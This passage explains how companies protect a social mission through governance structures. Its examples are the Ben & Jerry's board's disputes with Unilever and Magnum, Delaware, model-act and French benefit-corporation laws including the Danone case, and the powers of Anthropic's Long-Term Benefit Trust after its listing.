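| New products, product standards, marketing content, use of the trademark | The chief executive, but a majority of the board could block actions it reasonably judged to be at odds with the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |

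The board's only veto was over products, marketing and the trademark. Using it took six votes on a full board, so the nine independent directors could do so without Unilever's two. But the staff answered to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen, so the board could block an advertisement but depended on the chief executive to publish one.

The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. Cohen (2022) later filed the full text with a court in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*. The agreement includes a clause headed "No Third-Party Beneficiaries", which usually means that outsiders cannot enforce the contract. It also provides that the company's bylaws apply only until properly amended.

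The board got results for years without suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would betray the social mission, and according to the board, Unilever backed down. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, also credits the board with resisting cheaper ingredients and banning genetically modified ones in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

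### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in occupied Palestinian territory. In July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in the settlements. Unilever resisted for a year, according to Legal Newsline. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

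Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board complained to NBC News that this broke the acquisition agreement. Fried and Reiter explain that under Israeli law, a company that sells in Israel may not refuse to sell in the settlements, so the company could not leave the settlements without leaving Israel altogether.

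At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by permanently transferring the Israeli business to him, along with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name, without the independent board's consent.

The board voted 5–2 on 1 July to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, and asked the court to stop the transfer. Unilever replied that the deal had already closed (Fortune, 2022). At a hearing in August, the board argued that Zinger might give a new flavour a different political meaning. The judge seemed unimpressed, according to Legal Insurrection's *Court Denies Ben & Jerry’s Request to Stop Unilever’s Already-Consummated Sale*, and refused the injunction that month, despite the clause in the merger agreement that promised one.

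The two sides settled in December 2022. Zinger kept the business, and the board did not recover the trademark. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. In 2023, Unilever also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them.

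### Donations, statements and the chief executive

The settlement soon led to new disputes. Mittal chose two groups that, according to Fried and Reiter, supported the boycott movement against Israel. Unilever refused to consent, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. Unilever then rejected her next two choices.

The board sued again in November 2024. It said Unilever had blocked the donations, stopped four attempts to speak publicly about Israel and Gaza, and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims. Its chief executive had said that year that the group took no position on the war, but the board pointed out in the lawsuit that Unilever had taken a position on Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Fortune (2024)). In January 2025 the board added a claim that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump. Unilever said it would keep working with the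 board to find common ground, according to Fortune (2025).

Ben & Jerry's own chief executive, David Stever, left soon afterwards. The board says Unilever forced him out for cooperating with the board, without the consultation that the merger agreement required. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Even if the board is right, it was entitled only to be consulted, so Unilever could still have dismissed him after consulting it in good faith.

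Unilever also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, on the grounds that the trustees were resisting an audit. Greenfield gave up his ceremonial role in September 2025, saying the promised independence was gone.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This immediately disqualified Mittal, who had joined in 2008, and two others. The other three independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, and only the two linked to the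 owner remained (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)). The former directors also say Magnum refused to seat Chris Miller, whom they had chosen as a new director.

The merger agreement bars the owner from "removing" an independent director unless a majority of the others ask in writing. The former directors say Magnum removed them without such a request. But a director who reaches a term limit becomes ineligible, which is arguably different from being removed, and the agreement allowed changes to the bylaws. Magnum called its changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement".

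The Foundation won permission to join the lawsuit in March 2026, and Mittal separately sued Unilever for defamation. On 21 August Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed most of the main case. He ruled that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over appointing and removing directors. Claims over payments and board governance continue, mainly against Magnum, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026).

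The ruling exposed a serious weakness in the design. The agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to enforce its terms, but the owner chose the company's chief executive. If the independent directors cannot sue on the company's behalf, they have to rely on that chief executive to sue the owner. The Foundation had warned in its brief that this reading would make the board's rights "illusory".

Ten days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). They form a majority of the board, which now has five members. But Magnum, the owner, had said in January that it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then appoint the others. If Magnum kept to that plan, it in effect chose the first of the new independent directors.

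Cohen said the fight was about whether the brand would keep taking stands "that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In October he and Greenfield were exploring a buyout that would give employees shares. Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

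### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little. A company needs investors' money and large business partners, and its founders and staff often own shares, so the guardians face constant pressure to put profit first. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss them, and nobody can reward them for benefiting society because the benefit is hard to measure. They may therefore cost investors a great deal and still defeat their own purpose, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

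They count three companies in which self-appointed guardians can override investors for the sake of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit:

- Ben & Jerry's.
- OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days.
- Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can override the trust.

They leave out companies such as Patagonia, which has no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation has aims close to those of its investors. They predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. They say an investor override limits the damage guardians can do but makes it more likely that guardians will do too little.

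Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in the settlements, but Zinger can now sell it there indefinitely. Fried and Reiter also say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value shortly after the 2021 announcement, about thirty times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, put the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months and said state pension funds had sold almost $1 billion of their holdings.

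The evidence on investor losses is weak. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, and the news report they cite for the fall in its shares has a headline linking the fall to commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, but the headline of their source points to a failed deal with the drug maker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The pension funds' sales were not themselves losses, because other investors bought the shares. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

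### The case against the owner

The Foundation and the former directors say the owner broke an agreement it had signed. Unilever won the company partly by offering the independent board, and its chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." They say that Unilever then sold the Israeli rights without the board's consent and withheld money it owed, and that Magnum emptied the board. If they are right, the board failed because it could not enforce its rights, and a body with more power to enforce them might have succeeded.

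The two sides also disagree about what the mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that the board went beyond its mandate, because the mission in the articles is "nonpartisan" and the listed priorities are matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and genetically modified ingredients. The Foundation answers that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War spending, the Gulf War and gay rights before the sale. Both sides can cite the articles, which also mention eliminating injustices in "international communities".

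Another objection is that the directors may not have been so independent. If a bylaw change could disqualify half of them, investors had more power than Fried and Reiter suggest. They reply that the change may prove unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as if the owner could not remove the directors.

The count of three also depends on a narrow definition. The Reuters trustees, who also choose their own successors and can block a profitable takeover, have had no comparable crisis since 1984. But they have no say over products or marketing, so their record is mainly evidence that boards with narrower vetoes can avoid such crises.

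### Facts that would separate the two readings

It is unclear whether Unilever needed the board's consent to transfer the Israeli business. The veto covers actions by Ben & Jerry's chief executive, but the parent company made this transfer itself. The parties settled in 2022, so no court decided the question. If Unilever needed consent, its breach defeated the board's purpose. Otherwise, the directors misjudged their own power, which is one explanation Fried and Reiter offer.

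If Unilever could have refused the board's boycott in 2021, it shares the blame for whatever its investors lost. In 2023 another judge, Lorna Schofield, dismissed a shareholder lawsuit partly because Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the board's 2020 resolution, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. But she was deciding what Unilever had to tell its shareholders, not how far the board's powers went.

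The size of that loss is easier to investigate. Researchers could compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the days between the announcement and the results. A sharp relative fall then would support Fried and Reiter. If most of the fall came after the results, the boycott probably cost investors much less than $10 billion.

The new board's conduct will show whether the mission survived the change of directors. Cohen says Magnum has silenced the brand. The company replies that it has recently criticised the Trump administration over postal voting and taken stands on immigration enforcement and trans rights (Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026)). It did not list Gaza. A public stand that Magnum had tried to stop would be much better evidence of independence than these.

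## What benefit-corporation laws give stakeholders

Ben & Jerry's independent directors relied on a contract with the company's owner. A benefit-corporation law requires every director to consider outsiders' interests. Delaware, many other American states and France have passed such laws. Delaware calls a company covered by its law a public benefit corporation (PBC). These laws mostly change what directors must consider, and they leave the choice of directors to whoever had it before, usually the shareholders.

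### Delaware's balancing duty

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than the shareholders qualifies, including an artistic or religious one. An AI company could name the safe development of AI or the fastest possible spread of AI tools. The board decides how to balance that benefit, the shareholders' profit and the interests of the people the company affects, because the statute does not rank them.

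Suppose the board of such a company reads and discusses a report from its safety staff that calls a model risky, then approves the release because the revenue will pay for later research. Under section 365, the directors have done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision to hold the model back would get the same protection.

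Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking this balance, so directors who would profit from the release as shareholders can vote for it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith. The charter can therefore excuse that director from paying damages, which Delaware allows for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

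The business judgment rule already gives ordinary boards much the same protection, so PBC status probably adds most when the company is for sale. An ordinary Delaware board that has decided to sell control must generally seek the best price for shareholders, but a PBC's board can also consider how each buyer would affect the company's mission.

At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, picks the standards for measuring them and assesses the results. The charter or bylaws can require the company to publish the statement or get outside certification, but the statute requires neither. An AI company could therefore report on its safety record to its shareholders without sharing the report with its users.

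Section 367 lets shareholders sue over the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so the $2 million figure applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million. Shareholders of a private company worth $100 billion would need $2 billion of shares to sue, but only $2 million if the company went public at the same value.

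A charity, a pension fund or a group of employees with shares could reach that lower figure, but they would be suing as shareholders. An investor who thought the board too cautious could use the same section to demand more profit. Employees, users and members of the public who own no shares cannot sue under it. Under section 365, directors owe these non-shareholders no duty on account of their interests, though non-shareholders keep any rights they have under other laws, such as those on defective products.

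### The model act used in other states

Many other states based their laws on a model act promoted by B Lab, a non-profit that certifies companies as "B Corps". The act requires directors to "consider" the interests of various stakeholders. Penn State's *Benefit Corporations*, a teaching text, calls this a softer command than Delaware's requirement to "balance" interests.

The model act has stricter reporting requirements. A company must publish a benefit report every year and assess its social and environmental performance against an outside organisation's standard, though it can carry out the assessment itself.

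The act also provides for a "benefit director", who gives a yearly opinion on whether the company pursued its public benefit and whether its directors and officers met their duties. Listed companies must have one, and others may. Despite the title, shareholders elect and remove this director like any other, and the post carries no veto. It resembles the public directors Christopher Stone proposed in 1975, but without the federal nomination or the staff. In the version the Illinois General Assembly enacted, a company's bylaws can also give some of the role's powers to another person.

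Anyone who wants to enforce these duties must use a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. The clause reproduced in Penn State's *B Lab Statutory Model* rules out every other kind of claim and frees the company from paying damages for failing to pursue its benefit. A successful claimant can therefore get a court order against the company but no money from it. Under the version in the D.C. Code (2013), these parties can bring a proceeding:

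- the company itself
- a shareholder
- a director
- anyone who owns at least 5% of the company's parent
- anyone else named in the company's articles or bylaws.

A single director can thus go to court on the company's behalf, as Ben & Jerry's independent directors could not. The last item on the list could matter more to stakeholders, because a company could give a works council, a users' association or a safety institute the right to sue by naming it in the articles. A Delaware charter probably could not give such a body the right to enforce the balancing duty, because section 367 covers every type of action to enforce it.

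It is unclear whether any court has decided a benefit enforcement proceeding, and no leading judgment shows how a judge would apply the duty to "consider". *To B or not to B* (2017), a law-review note, argued that shareholders and some outside stakeholders should have more enforcement rights than the model act gives them. Wider rights could expose companies to conflicting lawsuits, because stakeholders disagree with one another. A company with a polluting plant could be sued by its workers if it closed the plant and by the neighbours if it kept it open.

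### The French mission committee

France's PACTE law of 2019 created an optional legal status, the *société à mission*, or mission-driven company. According to French Business Law's translation of the conditions, a company must state a purpose and social and environmental objectives in its articles of association. A mission committee, separate from the board and with at least one employee as a member, must monitor progress and report every year to the shareholders' meeting that approves the accounts. The committee can carry out any check it thinks appropriate, and the company must give it any document it needs. A company with fewer than 50 permanent employees can appoint a single mission officer instead of a committee, according to the text published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

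The committee's right to documents is more than Delaware law gives any outsider, but the committee has no board vote and no veto. Decisions remain with the company's managers, board and shareholders' meeting, according to a report to the French government published by Vie publique.

The employee seat on the committee also gives the workforce less say than it seems to. CFDT (2021), a French union confederation, noted that the law specifies how shareholders take part in monitoring the mission but barely defines the role of employees beyond that one seat. The law does not require the workforce to elect the person who fills it. Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain (2025) studied how these committees work and concluded that their distinctive role is to check managers' decisions against the company's purpose, rather than to let stakeholders participate.

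An independent verifier must also check whether the company is carrying out its objectives. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-1 du 2 janvier 2020* (2020) requires this at least every two years for most companies, starting within 18 months of registering the status. If the verifier finds that the company is missing an objective, or if the company breaks one of the other conditions, the public prosecutor or "any interested person" can go to court, according to French Business Law's *Article L210-11 of the French Commercial code*. A customer or a neighbour might qualify. But the judge can only order the company to stop calling itself a *société à mission*, with a fine if necessary to make it comply, which is a mild penalty for a company that has lost interest in its mission.

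| | Delaware PBC | Model act | *Société à mission* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular report | Every two years, to shareholders | Every year, published | Every year, to the shareholders' meeting |
| Outside check | Optional | Outside standard, but the company can assess itself | Independent verifier, usually every two years |
| Who can go to court | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth if listed | The company, shareholders, directors and anyone named in the articles | The prosecutor or any interested person |
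| Limit on what they can win | None specific to PBCs | No damages from the company | Loss of the label |

### Danone

The food company Danone became the first listed *société à mission* in June 2020. More than 99% of its shareholders approved the change, according to *Affaire Danone* (Petit, 2023). The purpose in its articles was to bring health through food to as many people as possible. The ten-member mission committee consisted of eight outside experts, one of Danone's independent directors and one employee (WBCSD, *Shareholders unanimously vote for Danone to become the first listed*). Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired it. The board of directors chose the experts, even though the committee's job was to check the board's work (Danone, *Es gibt Grund zum Feiern*).

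In November 2020 the investment fund Bluebell Capital wrote to Danone's directors, criticising the company's management and share price. Four days later, by Petit's account, Danone announced a reorganisation that would cut 2,000 jobs, 400 of them in France. One of the mission's four objectives was to give every employee a chance to influence the company's decisions, but the committee had no power to delay the plan.

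A second fund, Artisan Partners, joined the campaign, and the investors asked Danone to split the roles of chairman and chief executive. Emmanuel Faber, who had championed the new status, held both roles until the board removed him on 15 March 2021. In the announcement, Danone (2021) praised its "unique model of a purpose-driven company" but assigned the search for a new chief executive to the new chairman and the board's governance committee. The mission committee had no formal part in either decision.

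The committee continued its work and that spring presented its first annual report to the shareholders' meeting, according to wallstreet:online (2021). In May it was joined by Ron Oswald, who had led the international federation of food workers' unions for 20 years (Danone (2021)). Danone still has the status, and the committee published its latest report in April 2026. One of the committee's seven current members is an employee. Another sits on Danone's board and chairs the board's social responsibility committee, which gives the mission committee direct contact with the directors.

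*Governing the profit-with purpose corporation*, a study based on interviews, concluded that the status had kept Danone's social and environmental commitments stable through the crisis, although many people took Faber's removal as proof that the status was weak. Petit also argues that the status did not fail, because Danone kept it, but she thinks a listed company will struggle to reconcile a mission with its shareholders' demands.

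The affair did little to test the mission itself, because the funds complained about financial results and about Faber, and a new chairman could satisfy them without changing the articles. Removing the objectives would also have required two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting and brought bad publicity for little gain. Danone's experience is good evidence that a committee with a legal right to report can outlast the executive who set it up. But the law gave the committee no power to block decisions, so there is little reason to expect that such a committee could stop one the board cared about.

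### Does the status protect a mission?

The number of French companies with *société à mission* status rose from 88 at the end of 2020 to more than 2,600 by November 2026, according to Mediatico's *Sociétés à mission* (2026). That month the Communauté des entreprises à mission, an association that promotes the status, published a study of its effects with the accounting firm KPMG and the engineering school Mines Paris-PSL. In the study's survey, 38% of respondents said they had given something up for the mission. For 24% it was a client, and for 15% a product or service they could have sold.

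These refusals are the best sign that the status affects real decisions, but the figures probably overstate its effect. Carenews' *Sociétés à mission* (2026) reports that the researchers received about 500 responses to two questionnaires, so at most a fifth of the companies answered, and those proudest of their missions had the most reason to respond. Companies without the status also turn down clients, and the reported results don't compare the two groups. It would also help to know how much money the companies gave up through these refusals.

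Each company chooses its own mission, targets, committee members and verifier, so an unambitious company can make its verification easy to pass. When KPMG (2023) examined 50 of these companies, 56% of the mission reports lacked the verifier's opinion, which the law requires. The association now wants companies that fail a verification to have time to correct the problem.

The Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2026), a French think tank, has proposed requiring large companies to adopt a mission and debate it at their annual general meeting. This would extend missions beyond the companies that volunteer to adopt one, but the debate would still take place among shareholders.

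It is harder to tell how directors of American PBCs behave. Delaware boards need not publish their statements, and a board that rejects a profitable project seldom explains whether it would have done so if the company were not a PBC. The law lets directors protect a mission, and a committed board may well do so. But shareholders who disagree can elect different directors, and the law will protect them in the same way when they favour profit.

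Shareholders can also end a company's benefit-corporation status. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a commitment to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required an annual outside assessment of that commitment and a published report. xAI gave up the status in May 2024. The change was not widely known until 2025, when CNBC found it in state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

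Delaware has made it easier for a company to give up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still contained a section on special shareholder votes for certain charter amendments and mergers, but the legislature has since removed those requirements. A company becomes a PBC by amending its charter in the ordinary way, according to H2O, an open law casebook, and it can stop being one the same way. The amendment normally needs approval from the board and a majority of the outstanding shares. Founders who want the status to survive a change of owners have to write a higher threshold into the charter or require the consent of someone who does not want to sell.

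## Anthropic's trust and its power to elect directors

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation in 2023, but its founders thought this was not enough as long as only shareholders could elect and remove directors. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who would gradually gain the right to choose most of the board.

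### How the trust works

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law can serve an aim instead of particular people. Its aim, like the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Beneficiaries can ordinarily sue trustees who misuse a trust's property, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else has to be able to enforce it. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They mentioned no such right for users or the public.

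The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock has almost no financial value but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The number of these directors was to rise from one out of five to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The charter set the increase to three for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

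Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on rare decisions with very large consequences. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hostile states, even if that meant competitors released their models first.

The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably connected with the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the cost would clearly exceed the benefit. It must also give the trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

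Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The charter gave the trust five days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred shares carrying at least half of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company.

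Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher
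- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

### A majority in April 2026

Vox had reported that the trust would elect its first director in autumn 2023, but it did not do so until May 2024, when it chose Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent. By then Anthropic had passed its fundraising milestones. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, which drew on the incorporation documents, reported that the trust would be entitled to two of the five board seats from July 2024 and three from that November.

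The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, about 17 months after the trust became entitled to one. Anthropic announced that month that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The board had by then grown to seven. The trust's four directors are Narasimhan, Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The other three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

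Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years, and it met that deadline. But for those 17 months the trust went without the majority it was entitled to. Just before Narasimhan joined, the trust had chosen three of the six directors, enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. It is unclear why the trustees took so long, though vacancies in the trust may have slowed them down. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left the following April, before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute. Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that the trust had replaced neither.

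### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the total vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | A few special matters | No |
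| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of most of the directors | No |

Class F is a single share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute it, and that the founders would keep their votes even if they gave away nearly all their other shares. The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can usually direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Some decisions need a larger majority.

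If the founders cannot agree, Class F's votes generally divide in the same proportions as the public vote. Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish more of its safety tests, and 70% of the Class A votes favour it. If four founders oppose the proposal, all of Class F counts against it, leaving it with about 35% of the total vote. If no four founders agree, Class F also divides 70 to 30, and the proposal passes.

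The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61% of the total vote.

General shareholder matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the trust and the founders can together fill the whole board. The trust has more power in this arrangement because it chooses four of the seven directors, a simple majority. If those four agree, they can pass or block any ordinary proposal. Enlarging the board would not change this, because Class T covers a majority of the authorised seats.

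Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. Controlled companies are exempt from some rules on independent directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee.

### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that this might leave the trust with no real power. Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority had to be, and a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own much of the voting stock. He added that shareholders might never need to vote, because trustees who expected to lose might avoid doing anything investors disliked.

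Stein-Perlman found answers to some of his questions in the charter. Amending the trust's rights required the approval of 75% of the board as well as a shareholder vote. A board of five would need four votes in favor, so any two directors could block an amendment. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the trust well once it had elected three directors. According to his extracts, one way to meet the shareholder requirement in the early years was to win separate majorities of the founders' voting stock, the stock from the first major funding round and the preferred stock. Investors could not use that route unless the founders agreed. He was still worried about the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

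Those rules applied while Anthropic was a private company. Now that it is listed, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), whose newsletter went through the prospectus in detail. Public investors cannot overrule the trust by themselves, and Amazon's and Google's Class N shares generally carry no vote.

The employees would act through Class E. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E votes as covering "specified protections", which appear to include the trust's rights. The number of votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so an engineer who joined early and pledged a large holding has far more say than a recent recruit who has pledged nothing. German employees, by contrast, have one vote each when they elect directors.

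It is less certain that the founders and employees could act against the wishes of the trust's directors. A charter amendment normally needs the board's approval as well, and the trust chose most of Anthropic's board. The trust could also replace any of its directors who seemed likely to give in. But if the charter already lets other classes of shareholders end the trust's rights by vote, they would not need the board's approval.

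Anthropic's lawyers defended the original override as protection against trustees who make mistakes. Anthropic added that nobody is likely to get such a new structure right on the first attempt. It made the required supermajority grow with the trust's power because it expected experience to reduce the need for changes while the stakes rose. Stein-Perlman agreed that others might reasonably have some power over the trust, in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate, but objected mainly to the secrecy.

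The Ben & Jerry's case partly supports the lawyers' view, because its owner had no agreed way to overrule the independent directors and the two sides ended up in court. According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter similarly preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors could end the trust's control. But they were writing before the listing. The new override protects outside investors much less, because those investors have to rely on founders and staff to use it.

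Mowshowitz's main objection is that the founders will in practice run Anthropic for as long as it matters, even though the trust elects four directors and the founders only three. Several founders hold senior jobs at the company, so they make many decisions that never reach the board. The founders would also be the trust's most likely opponents in a serious dispute, such as one over whether to dismiss Dario Amodei, and they have half of the power needed to overrule it.

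The result would then depend on the employees. They are probably best placed to judge whether the trustees are right about a dangerous model, and those with the most Class E votes have given up a lot of money. But they also work for the founders, and many would lose money if a dispute hurt the share price. If the employees sided with the trustees, the founders could not remove the trust's rights, so the size of the majority required from Class E matters a great deal.

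Anthropic says in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which gives them less financial reason to rush. Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that the structure may lead to decisions against the company's financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The seven founders will probably resist shareholder pressure better than an ordinary board would. But the trust was meant to check Anthropic's leaders as well as its investors, and the founders' good intentions don't replace that check.

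### Could the trust stop a release?

The trustees have a right to appoint directors and a role as advisers. Nothing Anthropic has disclosed gives them a direct veto over the release of a model, and under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could ask for the test results and urge the company to wait. They could also try to persuade the four directors they had chosen, who together have enough votes to stop the release if it comes before the board. If one of the four disagreed, the vote would go four to three in favour of release. The trustees could then replace that director, but the new one would still have to use independent judgment. These steps could take weeks, and the company could release the model before they were complete.

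The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, but its directors can vote to do so, as any board majority can. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had chosen three of the five directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* interprets the 2026 prospectus the same way.

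After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried customers and investors that a similar crisis could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, thought it could. The trust had not elected any directors at the time of the OpenAI crisis, and Hadfield's view has become more convincing since the trust gained its majority.

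The trust's influence so far is visible mainly in its choice of directors. It chose both members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. The committee is probably the trust's best way to influence a model release, though its existence does not show that it can stop one. Trustees may also have changed decisions through private advice, which would leave little public trace. In April 2026, Shah, who chairs the trust, described its job as appointing directors who will balance the company's commitments to its shareholders and its mission, and did not mention reviewing models.

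No group affected by Anthropic's decisions has a seat on the board or in the trust. The trustees are experts who are supposed to consider everyone's interests. Users, and workers whose jobs AI might replace, have no part in choosing them. Anthropic's employees come closest to having formal power. Class E gives them a say in changing the structure, but no director of their own.

### The trustees and their critics

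Anthropic chose the first trustees, so some people doubted from the start that the trustees would stand up to the company. TheWrap noted that at least two had connections to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and was also close to Anthropic's leaders. Trustees from the same circle might share the founders' concern about AI risk but also their confidence in Anthropic.

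By late October 2026, Shah was the only original trustee left. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month. The fifth seat was empty. In January the trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court (Anthropic (2026)), but he was no longer a trustee by late October.

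This turnover weakens the complaint that Anthropic handpicked its overseers, because the later trustees were chosen by other trustees. The complaint still has some force, since the chair was part of the original selection and the trustees must consult Anthropic about each appointment. The Reuters trustees also choose their successors, but their nomination committee includes judges and press associations, while Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside participants.

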